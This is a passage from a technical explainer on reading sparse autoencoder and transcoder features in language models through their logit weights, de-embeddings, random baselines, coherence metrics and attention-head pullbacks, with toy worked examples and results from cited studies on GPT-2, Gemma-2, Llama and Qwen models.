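| Change to the profile | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 50 tokens up by 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 tokens down by 3 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 4.0 |
| Half up by 2, half down by 2 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.7 |

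A 2024 logit-lens analysis of GPT-2 small, which Liu and Deng later built on, found prediction, suppression and partition features among the SAE features in the layer-8 residual stream, using names from earlier work on neurons. Prediction features have a positively skewed distribution of logit weights and promote a recognizable set of tokens, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in one form. The features with the highest kurtosis promote only a few tokens, often a closing bracket or quotation mark. Suppression features have negative skewness and suppress a larger set of tokens. Partition features have a large standard deviation and, in the clearest cases, a distribution with two humps that separate tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter.

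The boundaries are loose, particularly between suppression and partition features, and the analysis set no thresholds. Unlike skewness and kurtosis, the standard deviation also grows with the decoder vector's length, so it identifies partition features only when the vectors have comparable lengths.

A profile can also have no visible structure, with a plain bell curve and unrelated tokens at both ends. The statistics alone can't establish that a profile lacks structure. Moving ten tokens up by five standard deviations in the first constructed profile would raise the kurtosis only from 3.0 to about 3.1, yet those ten tokens could form a clear list. Filtering by kurtosis will miss such features.

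The bottom of the list also needs reading, because a feature pushes the lowest-weighted tokens down relative to the rest whenever it fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore give their labelling model the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens. But in the GPT-2 features, the bottom tokens were often uninterpretable, and a feature's top and bottom tokens rarely both made sense. One exception promoted "Mr" and men's names and gave its lowest weights to words for women. Its profile lacked the negative skewness of a suppression feature, so the statistics would not have drawn attention to its bottom tokens.

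### How feature browsers and circuit studies show the lists

Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up sparse features, has a dashboard for each feature. It typically lists the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights and shows a histogram of all the weights, next to passages on which the feature fires. The histogram can correct a misleading impression from the list. For one GPT-2 feature, the top tokens suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space. Splitting the histogram into tokens in capitals and all other tokens showed that the feature promotes a much wider range of tokens in capitals.

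Recent circuit studies use the same combination of passages and tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they have not yet produced. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an", and its circuit contains features for "accountant". The diagrams show each group of features with its top passages and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. The paper labels other features in the circuit "say a/an" because they directly promote these articles.

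Hanna and Ameisen also use the lists to select features automatically. They count a feature as relevant to planning if it is active at the last position and passes one of two tests. Either it promotes the planned word or the beginning of that word, or the word appears in five of its ten top passages. Logit weights are practical for the first test because the search is for a particular word and doesn't require a precise label for the feature. They would miss a feature that steers the model towards "an" only through later layers, so the top passages are a useful second test.

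They compute the direct effects for links in a circuit while holding the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values for the prompt. This makes the contributions add up exactly, but it leaves out a feature's effect on the divisor, which the toy feature showed.

### Replacing tokens with readout features

Even a correct logit weight may be hard to interpret, because a token is an awkward unit of meaning. "Bug" has one unembedding vector for insects and software faults, while synonyms and translations have separate vectors. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, address both problems by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. Each row becomes

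$$u_w = \mu + \sum_i c_{w,i}\, d_i + r_w,$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is the direction of readout feature $i$, $c_{w,i}$ is how much of it the token uses, and $r_w$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the main experiments, each token uses at most 256 readout features. Training also penalizes errors in the logit of the model's top prediction, because two reconstructions with equally large errors can distort the logits by different amounts.

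Multiplying the equation by a vector splits the vector's score for a token into signed contributions. In the toy model, suppose that $(0, 1, 0)$ is a readout feature for the past tense and $(0, 0, 1)$ is one for speech. The unembedding of "said" is their sum, so a feature with decoder vector $(0, 1, 2)$ would give "said" a weight of 3, with 1 from the past tense and 2 from speech. The same feature would promote "says" with a weight of 2 and "walked" with a weight of 1.

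He and colleagues apply the method to hidden states. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B puts "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The readout features contribute 20.43 logits to this difference and the unexplained remainder contributes −0.06. Features for software defects contribute the most. Looking up the rows closest to the difference between the two unembedding vectors is much less informative, because it mainly returns variants such as "Bug", "bugs" and "BUG", with "glitch" and "flaw" further down. Top-token lists for sparse features can have the same problem, since variants of one word may fill most of the list.

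The main test used 8,009 logit differences from six models. A reconstruction passed if it favoured the right token and its error was less than half the true difference. The method passed on 72 to 81 percent of the differences, depending on the model, and beat the best simpler method by 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points. Its median relative error was 10.1 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for a regression on neighbouring rows. It passed on 23 percent of the differences where two tokens were nearly tied and on 97 percent of the largest differences.

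The comparison left out two Gemma-4 models because they pass each logit through $30\tanh(\text{logit}/30)$. This cap also affects direct logit attribution. Adding 4.5 to a logit of 0 raises the capped value by about 4.5, but adding it to a logit of 30 raises it by only 1.7. In a separate test, He and colleagues replaced the whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction. In one of the Gemma-4 models, the reconstruction captured 83 percent of the variance in the rows, but the top prediction stayed the same for only 33 percent of hidden states, compared with 89 to 90 percent in the three Qwen3.5 models.

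The contributions separate word senses. On Qwen3.5-2B, eight readout features per sense identified the meaning of an ambiguous word in new sentences with 89.9 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 95.8 percent for the full hidden state and 40.8 percent for features chosen with shuffled labels. The method can also connect translations. A lens fitted on English text decoded a hidden state as "London", a lens fitted on Chinese text decoded the same state as the Chinese word for London, and the same readout feature dominated both scores. Plain logit weights use no fitted lens, so they don't depend on a fitting corpus in this way, but a multilingual token list can hide the same kind of overlap.

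This extra detail makes the reading longer and less stable. On Qwen3.5-2B, it typically takes 76 readout features to account for 80 percent of the total absolute contribution to a score, so a diagram with only a few features shows only part of that contribution. Retraining with a different random seed also changes the individual features, although a new dictionary recovers 72 to 75 percent of the tokens that two earlier ones agree on for a given comparison. Training takes about 6 to 12 hours per model on one graphics processor.

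The method is useful for reading sparse features mainly because the equation applies to a decoder vector just as well as to a hidden state. But the accuracy figures may not carry over, because He and colleagues trained and tested the reconstruction on hidden states. A single decoder vector can point in directions where the unexplained part of the unembedding matters more. Printing the remainder $r_w \cdot g$ beside the contributions would show whether it does.

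## Telling a meaningful token list from noise

Sorting a vector's token scores always produces a top ten, even when the vector is random. In a study by Geva and colleagues, annotators linked 16 percent of the top tokens of random vectors to a concept, so a list can look meaningful by chance. To judge a feature's list, it helps to know how high a meaningless vector's top scores would be and how similar its top tokens would be to each other.

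### What chance lets through

The simplest test is a z-score cut-off. Golimblevskaia and colleagues assume that a connection in the weights is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others. They keep tokens with a z-score above 4 in GPT-2 and above 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

Suppose that the scores of a meaningless vector follow a normal distribution. In a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the expected number above a cut-off $c$ is

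$$V\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(c)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $c$. For the three models, this gives:

| Model | Vocabulary | Cut-off | Expected tokens above it | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 128,256 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 256,000 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 58% |

One token above the cut-off is therefore weak evidence. Across the 24,576 features of a GPT-2 transcoder layer, chance alone would produce about 39,000 such tokens. Reducing the expected number of chance tokens to 0.1 per feature would require a cut-off of about 4.6 in GPT-2 and 4.9 in Gemma-2. The tenth token on a meaningless list would have a z-score of about 3.5 in GPT-2 and just under 4 in Gemma-2.

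Tokens that appear in the list by chance are less of a problem on the input side, because running each candidate through the model filters them out. Golimblevskaia and colleagues have no such check for promoted tokens, which they warn may be noisy.

The last column of the table also assumes that tokens pass or fail independently, which they don't. For vectors drawn at random, the correlation between two tokens' scores equals the cosine between their embeddings. If "freezer" has a z-score of 4 and another form of the word has a cosine of 0.7 with it, the second form has about a 5 percent chance of passing too, roughly 1,500 times the chance for an unrelated token. The expected number of passing tokens stays the same, but related tokens tend to pass together, so a random vector can easily have three forms of one word at the top of its list.

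### Why real vocabularies depart from the bell curve

A token's score is proportional to the length of its vector, and some vectors are longer than others. If 1 percent of GPT-2's tokens had vectors twice as long as the rest, a cut-off of 4 would let through about 12 tokens per random vector instead of 1.6, and nearly 11 of the 12 would come from that 1 percent.

The longest unembedding vectors also tend to be the least useful for labelling. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) look for the tokens that best represent each attention head in GPT-2 small. They found that normalizing the unembedding vectors shortens those of the less interpretable tokens, so before ranking tokens they subtract the mean unembedding vector from each one and divide the result by its length.

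Normalizing the unembedding vectors can misrepresent which tokens a feature promotes most, because the model doesn't normalize them. A token with a longer vector does get a larger logit increase. It therefore makes sense to keep the logit weights as the main list and print the normalized ranking beside it. Tokens near the top of both are the safest basis for a label.

Some tokens in the vocabulary have also had little training. Developers usually build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, separately from the model and often on different text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for under-trained tokens by looking for unusual embeddings. They then tested the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary with prompts that would make a model repeat a normal token, and counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1 percent. They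 confirmed 49 such tokens in GPT-2 Medium, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in the first-generation Gemma 2B. Across models, under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary.

These tokens can fill a list together. At every training step, the unembedding vectors of all tokens that never occur receive similar updates, so they come to point in a similar direction. A decoder vector that points partly the same way will promote "InstoreAndOnline", "reportprint" and similar tokens as a group, even though they have no meaning in common. At the bottom of a list, the same tokens may reflect something real, since Land and Bartolo suggest that the shared direction lets the model give very low logits to tokens that are never correct.

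On the input side, the effect of unused tokens depends on the model. If the embedding matrix is separate from the unembedding matrix and training applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks unused weights, the embeddings of unused tokens end up close to zero. Their dot products are then too small to put them near the top of the list, but cosine similarity divides by their tiny lengths and can rank them at the top again.

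The simplest solution is to remove these tokens before computing the mean and standard deviation. Land and Bartolo publish lists of such tokens for many models. They also describe a way to find tokens that ordinary text can never produce, which is to decode each token to a string, tokenize the string again and check whether the same token comes back.

Ordinary tokens can also appear in too many lists. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, study hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. When they compared the models' internal vectors with one another, they generally found hubs that were noise.

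The hubs in the models' predictions, by contrast, were frequent tokens such as "the" and the comma. In each of five models, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 of 50,000 contexts. These predictions were also often correct. On one collection of texts, the model Pythia was correct 39 percent of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28 percent of the time otherwise.

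Hubs, the tokens that appear in many features' lists, are easy to count. The top-ten lists of 24,576 features have 245,760 places, or about five for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. If a token appears in 500 lists, its presence in any one of them is weak evidence about that feature. But the results of Nielsen and colleagues give a reason not to delete such tokens automatically, because many features may really promote "the".

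### Random and shuffled baselines

Putting random vectors through the same calculation as the feature corrects for all these departures, because the comparison then uses the real token vectors, with their unequal lengths, shared directions and clusters of related words. The analyst still has to decide how random the vectors should be.

*Prediction is not Explanation*, a 2025 paper, tests whether vectors from BERT can predict the properties of concepts, and compares the results with two baselines that contain nothing to learn. One fills the whole table of properties with random numbers. The other gives each concept as many properties as it originally had, but chooses them at random. The second baseline scores significantly better than the first, so a researcher who used only the first baseline might conclude that BERT had learned randomly assigned properties.

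For features, the equivalent of the weak baseline is a vector of independent random numbers. Real decoder vectors are more concentrated along some directions in the residual stream than others, and those directions may happen to line up with clusters of tokens. A stricter baseline preserves this concentration by drawing random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the layer's decoder vectors. Shuffling the entries of real decoder vectors preserves the sizes of the entries but not the directions of the vectors, so this baseline is between the other two in strictness.

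Formulas are a poor substitute for an empirical baseline. Yamagiwa and colleagues derived a normal distribution for the overlap between random subspaces and compared it with the overlaps between the weights of real attention heads. Even for the type of pairing that came closest, the spread of the overlaps differed noticeably from the theoretical one. They advise caution when testing significance against the theoretical distribution and recommend a baseline computed from observed weights.

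The other features in the layer can serve as a baseline. Each token's score is standardized by subtracting its average over all the features and dividing by its standard deviation over them. A standardized score of 5 means that the token's score for this feature is five standard deviations above its average. This corrects for long vectors, under-trained tokens and hubs. It also lowers the score of a common token that many features really promote, so it shouldn't be the only test.

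A random baseline for a whole layer takes a few lines:

```text
remove under-trained and unreachable tokens

for each of 1,000 random vectors with the mean and
covariance of the layer's decoder vectors:
    compute the profile exactly as for a feature
    record the tenth-highest z-score
    record the similarity of the top ten tokens

for each feature:
    print the share of random vectors that do as well
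```

For GPT-2, the random vectors add about 4 percent to the computation needed for the layer's profiles. Even if a feature has to beat 999 of every 1,000 random vectors, about 25 of 24,576 meaningless features would still pass.

### The classifier of Liu and Deng

Ten tokens may all have high scores and still have nothing to do with each other. Liu and Deng built a classifier that tests whether the tokens are related, without a person or a language model reading the lists. They started with 23 candidate metrics, including the share of tokens with the same capitalization, the variety of prefixes and several measures of inequality between scores. Many of these were highly correlated. They kept three that overlap only moderately, with average rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in Gemma-2-9B. They chose these three for variety rather than for accuracy on features whose meaning was already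 known.

The first metric is string similarity. The Levenshtein distance $D(a,b)$ between two tokens $a$ and $b$ is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The metric divides this distance by $M(a,b)$, the number of characters in the longer token, averages the result over all 45 pairs of the top ten tokens and subtracts the average from 1:

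$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{45}\sum_{\text{pairs } a,b}\frac{D(a,b)}{M(a,b)}.$$

The second metric is the average cosine similarity between the same tokens' embeddings:

$$C = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}.$$

The third is the entropy of the top hundred scores $s_i$, after a softmax has turned them into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{100} e^{s_j}}.$$

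The entropy $H$ is low when a few tokens dominate, and reaches its maximum of $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ when all hundred scores are equal. A feature counts as "semantic" if $S$ and $C$ are above their cut-offs and $H$ is below its cut-off.

None of the metrics has a natural cut-off, because their distributions are continuous, without a gap between good and bad lists. Liu and Deng therefore chose a calibration layer about two thirds of the way through each model, took the median of each metric there and applied the same three numbers to every other layer. For promoted tokens, the cut-offs are:

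| Model | Calibration layer | String similarity | Cosine similarity | Entropy | Even split with that entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.61 | 1.8 tokens |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.55 | 1.7 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.91 | 18 tokens |

The last column is $e^H$, the number of equally strong tokens that would give the same entropy. The entropy test is much stricter for Gemma-2 than for Llama. In Gemma-2, a feature that promotes only two tokens, both equally, fails because its entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A Llama feature could promote 18 tokens equally and still pass. The cosine cut-off is also more than three times as high in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama.

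The entropy test is also sensitive to scale. Doubling all the scores makes the softmax more uneven and lowers the entropy, although the ranking and the shape of the profile stay the same. For promoted tokens, Liu and Deng normalize each decoder vector first, so its length doesn't affect the result. They don't normalize on the input side, where the entropy cut-offs for the two Gemma models round to 4.605, practically the maximum. At the 2-billion-parameter model's cut-off, the top hundred scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03. The input-side test therefore probably depends as much on the encoder vector's length as on whether a few tokens stand out.

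### Pass rates and cut-offs

Averaged over all layers, 24.0 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B passed all three tests for promoted tokens, along with 25.6 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Each test passes half of the calibration layer's features by design. If the three tests were independent, 12.5 percent of that layer's features would pass all three, and if they always agreed, 50 percent would. The share of features that passes all three in that layer therefore measures how much the tests overlap, so the percentages above shouldn't be read as the share of features with a meaningful token list.

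Liu and Deng moved all three cut-offs together to see how the rates would change. At the 25th percentile, each test rejects only the worst quarter of the calibration layer, while at the 75th it accepts only the best quarter:

| Percentile | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 40th | 32.3% | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| 50th | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 60th | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
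| 75th | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

In Gemma-2-2B, the share of semantic features can therefore be a half or a tenth, depending on the cut-off. The ranking of the layers depends much less on the cut-off. For promoted tokens, its correlation with the ranking at the median was at least 0.95 in all three models, so comparisons between layers are more reliable than the share itself.

The input-side results are more sensitive to the choice of cut-off. Gemma-2-2B's average rate was 24.7 percent with the cut-off at the median, but it fell from 20.3 to 7.6 percent as the cut-off moved from the 55th to the 65th percentile. The correlation between layer rankings dropped as low as 0.72. A likely reason is that the cut-offs are so close to the maximum entropy.

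Applying the same cut-offs to random vectors would make the rates easier to interpret. A rate of 24 percent would be impressive if 5 percent of random vectors passed, but would mean little if 20 percent did.

### A language model as judge

To check the classifier, Liu and Deng had another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judge whether each feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. For each of the three models and both sides, they sampled eight layers and took from each layer 1,000 features that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three. They did not show the judge which features had passed.

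They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.83, with a range from 0.80 to 0.87. Since half of the features in each sample had passed, $p_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to agreement on about 92 percent of features.

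This is good evidence that the classifier separates clear cases, but the sample left out features that passed only one or two of the three tests, for which a second opinion would be most useful. If about a quarter of features pass all three tests and a similar share fail all three, these omitted features make up about half of the dictionary. Agreement over all features would almost certainly be lower.

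The judge was also given only the tokens, so it assessed whether a list is coherent, not whether the feature behaves as the list suggests. If later layers cancelled everything a feature contributed towards "freezer" and "ice", both the classifier and the judge would still accept its list.

### What string similarity misses

String similarity works well for different forms of one word, but it compares spelling rather than meaning. "Said" and "sand" have a similarity of 0.75, while "said" and "told" have 0.25. Two words in different scripts normally have a similarity of zero, even if they are exact translations.

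A list can pass the string-similarity cut-off even if it contains some synonyms and translations. Liu and Deng show a Gemma-2-9B feature that promotes several forms of "your", along with equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. Its string similarity is 0.36, well above the cut-off of 0.195, because the English forms resemble each other. If forms of one word had an average similarity of 0.7 and all other pairs 0.1, a list of ten tokens would pass with five such forms, even if the other five were translations, synonyms or unrelated tokens.

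A list made up entirely of synonyms or translations is more likely to fail the string test, however clear its meaning. The comparison with the judge was unlikely to reveal this, because the sample excluded features that passed some tests and failed others. A list of translations would normally have a high cosine similarity, so even if it failed the string test, it would pass at least one other. The judge was instructed to count translations as coherent, along with close families of words such as planets or kitchen appliances.

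The opposite error is also possible. Another feature in the Gemma-2-9B sample promotes "Ex", "ex", "EXC", "exh" and "eks". It passes all three tests, but it seems to promote a spelling rather than a concept. That may be a good description of the feature, but the judge is instructed to reject tokens that share a few letters and differ in meaning. It is also instructed to reject lists of punctuation, which would rule out the closing-bracket features that are among the clearest in GPT-2.

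When a set of tokens shares neither spelling nor a narrow meaning, a researcher can test a specific hypothesis against the whole profile. The 2024 logit-lens analysis of GPT-2 small used a method from genetics for this. The method keeps a running total down the sorted vocabulary, which rises at each token in a chosen set, such as past-tense verbs, and falls at every other token. A high peak means the set is concentrated near the top. This can detect a feature that slightly raises thousands of capitalized tokens, which a top-ten list would represent badly.

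The method needs the right sets in advance, and mistakes in the sets carry over to the results. In the GPT-2 analysis, an automatic tagger supplied the verbs, and its list of "-ing" verbs wrongly included "Viking", "Ring" and "String". The feature for "-ing" verbs didn't promote these words, so they looked like exceptions to a pattern that the feature followed closely.

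## Inputs that reach a feature through earlier layers and attention

A de-embedding score measures only the direct path from a token to a feature. The same token also activates features in earlier layers, and attention heads bring in information from other positions. A deeper feature's activation depends on a dot product with the residual stream, which already contains all of these contributions, so the tokens at the top of its de-embedding list may not be the ones that activate it.

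Suppose the toy model has an earlier feature with encoder vector $(0, 2, 2)$, bias $-2$ and decoder vector $(1, 0, 0)$. It fires at 2 on "Smith" and stays silent on "kowski" and "cat". On "Smith" it adds $(2, 0, 0)$ to the stream, and the dot product of that with the toy feature's encoder vector $(2, 1, 0)$ is 4:

| Token | De-embedding score | Through the earlier feature | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
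| "kowski" | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "Smith" | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| "cat" | −2 | 0 | −3.5 |

"kowski" still tops the list, even though "Smith" now excites the feature more than twice as much. The scores are correct for the direct path, but they leave out most of what the feature receives on "Smith". They can also overstate the feature's total input. If another earlier feature fired at 2 on "kowski" and wrote $(-1, 0, 0)$, it would subtract 4 and stop the toy feature from firing on its own top token.

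### A feature for "all" in Gemma-2-2B

Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe an example among the transcoder features of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 8684 in layer 20 (L20F8684) fires on variants of the word "all". Its strongest de-embedding tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates the feature when the model processes it. Each is the end of a name (Phnom Penh, de Gaulle, Kaiser Permanente), a pattern unrelated to "all". The embeddings of such tokens may be unusual enough to put them high on many features' lists. Counting how often they appear on other features' lists would test this.

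To find out what does activate the feature, the team ran the prompt "The team completed all" through Circuit Tracer. This tool, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe, splits a feature's pre-activation on one prompt into contributions from token embeddings, earlier features and transcoder errors. The two largest contributions to L20F8684 came from the embedding of "all" and from L18F8684, a feature two layers earlier. (The shared number is only an index within each layer's dictionary.) The team then traced L18F8684 in the same way:

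| Receiving feature | Source | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| L20F8684 | Embedding of "all" | +8.91 |
| L20F8684 | L18F8684 | +8.03 |
| L18F8684 | Embedding of "all" | +60.67 |
| L18F8684 | L0F1735 | +8.39 |

The de-embedding list works well for L18F8684. Its strongest tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL", and the embedding contributes about seven times as much as the next source. Contributions can be compared only within one receiving feature, because 60.67 and 8.91 also depend on the lengths of the two encoder vectors.

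Golimblevskaia and colleagues present the pair as two mechanisms, with L18F8684 responding directly to its token and L20F8684 responding to L18F8684. The numbers fit the second mechanism less well, because on this prompt L20F8684 received slightly more from the embedding of "all" than from L18F8684. The direct list therefore failed even though that embedding was the largest contributor.

This is possible because the two rankings compare a token with different alternatives. The fixed list compares "all" with about 256,000 other tokens, almost none of which are in the prompt. Circuit Tracer compares its embedding with the other sources present, such as the remaining words and the active features. A token ranked thousandth on the list could still contribute more than anything else on a prompt that contains none of the 999 tokens above it. In the toy model, "Smith" contributes its score of 1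 regardless of what "kowski" would have contributed in its place.

The +8.91 may also include more than the direct path. Hanna and Ameisen, who use the same algorithm, explain that a "direct effect" can pass through the residual stream alone or also through the OV matrices of attention heads. If a head at the position of "all" attends to that same position, it can add a transformed copy of the embedding, which Circuit Tracer counts as part of the embedding's contribution. The de-embedding score of "all" may therefore be well below 8.91.

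The failure of "Penh" to activate L20F8684 is easier to explain. L18F8684 probably doesn't activate on "Penh", so L20F8684 misses a contribution of about 8. A higher direct score might not make up for that, especially if other components lower the pre-activation.

### Inheriting tokens from earlier features

One remedy is to give a feature the tokens of the earlier features that feed it. If $g_j$ is the decoder vector of an earlier transcoder feature and $f$ the encoder vector of the later one, the fixed connection between them is

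$$c_j = g_j \cdot f.$$

In the toy model it is $(1, 0, 0) \cdot (2, 1, 0) = 2$. Golimblevskaia and colleagues work through a model from the first layer to the last, so that every earlier feature already has its tokens when a later one needs them:

```text
for each layer, from first to last:
    for each feature in the layer, with encoder vector f:
        candidates = tokens with outlying de-embedding scores
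        for each earlier layer:
            c = decoder vectors of that layer @ f
            for each earlier feature whose c has a z-score above 3:
                add that feature's tokens to the candidates
        run each candidate through the model
        keep the ones that activate the feature
```

L20F8684's connection to L18F8684 is an extremely strong outlier, so the procedure adds "All", "all" and "ALL" to the candidates. L18F8684 in turn has a strong connection to L0F1735 in the first layer. Both connections also appeared in the Circuit Tracer graph for the prompt, which is some evidence that they matter in practice. However, Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't claim they would appear in every text containing "all".

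The same approach works on a GPT-2 feature that resembles the toy one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports a layer-6 feature whose strongest fixed connections to the first layer are with the features for Eastern European and English surnames. Together, these two connections suggest that the layer-6 feature represents surnames in general. A researcher who took tokens from only the stronger of the two would have chosen too narrow a label.

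The cut-off of 3 lets many connections through. Gemma-2-2B's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If the connection weights were normally distributed, about 22 features per layer would pass by chance. A layer-20 feature has 20 earlier layers, so it would have about 440 connections by chance, each with its own tokens. Such a low cut-off is usable because the final step of the procedure runs the candidates through the model.

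A connection weight also leaves out how strongly the earlier feature fires. The weight of 2 in the toy model produces a contribution of 4 because the earlier feature fires at 2 on "Smith". If it fired at 0.1, the contribution would be 0.2 and "Smith" would stay below the threshold. Weights between features are also subject to interference, which means some large weights have no effect on real text. One correction adjusts the weights by how the features fire on a dataset, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that this can make the result depend on that dataset.

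Even with the right activations, a transcoder only approximates its MLP. The part of the MLP's output that it fails to reproduce also reaches the later feature, but no earlier feature carries that part, so we can't use an earlier feature's tokens to interpret it. Hanna and colleagues warn that a circuit diagram may miss important mechanisms when much of the flow through the circuit comes from these errors.

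### The first MLP's output as an extended embedding

For the first layer, there is a way to avoid transcoder errors, which is to run every token's embedding through the real MLP. With $m(e_t)$ for what the first MLP adds when it receives only token $t$'s embedding, the extended score is

$$f \cdot \bigl(e_t + m(e_t)\bigr).$$

If the earlier toy feature stands for the whole first MLP, the extended scores are 5 for "Smith", 3 for "kowski" and −2 for "cat". Adding the bias of −1.5 gives the pre-activations in the first table. The MLP is nonlinear, but without input from other positions it always produces the same output for a given token. A researcher can therefore compute the extended embeddings once, as a fixed matrix, and use them for every feature after the first MLP.

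McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, use the first MLP's output alone, without the token embedding $e_t$, and call it the "effective embedding". When they deleted $e_t$ from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

This result casts doubt on ordinary de-embeddings for GPT-2 features beyond the first layer, because they measure the contribution of a vector the model doesn't need. The tied embeddings may be part of the reason. If a token's own embedding stays in the stream, it tends to raise the logit of that same token, which is rarely the right continuation, so a different representation of the current token may work better. But the loss is an average, and individual features may still read the original embedding. The result also can't be carried over to Gemma-2-2B,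 which has tied embeddings too, but where the embedding of "all" was by far the largest contributor to a feature as late as layer 18.

The effective embedding is only an approximation. McDougall and colleagues tested it on an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. For the tokens the head attended to most, they kept only the part of the head's input that pointed along the token's effective embedding. Attention to those tokens, which averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. Nine more layers had processed the tokens by then, and much of what the head used was outside the effective embedding. The extended score leaves out the same nine layers, so it probably has a similar weakness.

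They got closer with what they call the context-free residual state. To compute it, they ran the model with each position able to attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker, then took the residual stream just before the head. When they used this vector instead of the effective embedding, the median change was −0.06. The vector includes the contributions of all the earlier MLPs and of heads that attend to the token itself, but leaves out the rest of the text.

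The same method would work for a sparse feature. A researcher would run each vocabulary entry after a start marker, record the residual stream at the feature's layer, and take its dot product with the feature's encoder vector. For GPT-2, this would require processing about 100,000 token positions, compared with the 24 million tokens that Golimblevskaia and colleagues processed to record activations. The method requires running the model as well as using its weights, but it needs no corpus, and the recorded vectors can be reused for every feature in the layer.

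### Pulling the encoder vector back through an attention head

Extended embeddings deal with a token's effect at its own position. An attention head can also take information from an earlier position and deliver it to the one where the feature fires. Leaving out normalization and biases, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ before the head's layer, $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to that position, and $W_{OV}$ is its OV matrix. The contribution from position $j$ to the feature's pre-activation is then

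$$f \cdot \left(A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j\right) = A_{ij}\left(W_{OV}^{\top} f\right) \cdot x_j.$$

The vector $W_{OV}^{\top} f$ works like an encoder vector that reads position $j$ instead of position $i$. Multiplying it by the token embeddings gives a new list of tokens, ranked by how strongly each would activate the feature if it were at the position the head attends to. Dunefsky and colleagues call this step a pullback.

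Suppose a head in the toy model has the OV matrix

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pulled-back vector is $(1, -1, 1)$. Add the first name "Piotr" to the vocabulary, with embedding $(0, -1, 1)$:

| Token | Direct score | Score through the head |
|---|---|---|
| "kowski" | 3 | 0 |
| "Smith" | 1 | 0 |
| "cat" | −2 | 0 |
| "Piotr" | −1 | 2 |

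"Piotr" has a negative direct score, so the feature is less likely to fire on the name itself. If "Smith" follows and the head at "Smith" puts half its attention on "Piotr", then "Piotr" adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ to the feature's pre-activation at "Smith". Without the earlier feature from the first table, this raises the pre-activation from −0.5 to 0.5, and the feature fires.

The two lists need separate labels. Tokens in the direct list support firing at their own position, while tokens in the pulled-back list support firing at a later one. Merging the lists would suggest that the feature fires on "Piotr".

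Tests of attention heads alone suggest that OV matrices are worth reading this way. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) multiply a head's OV matrix by the embeddings on one side and the unembeddings on the other to score every pair of tokens by how strongly the head promotes the second when it attends to the first. This is the same as a pullback with an unembedding vector in place of the feature's encoder vector. They then checked whether heads that link, for example, countries to their capitals in the weights also do so when the model runs.

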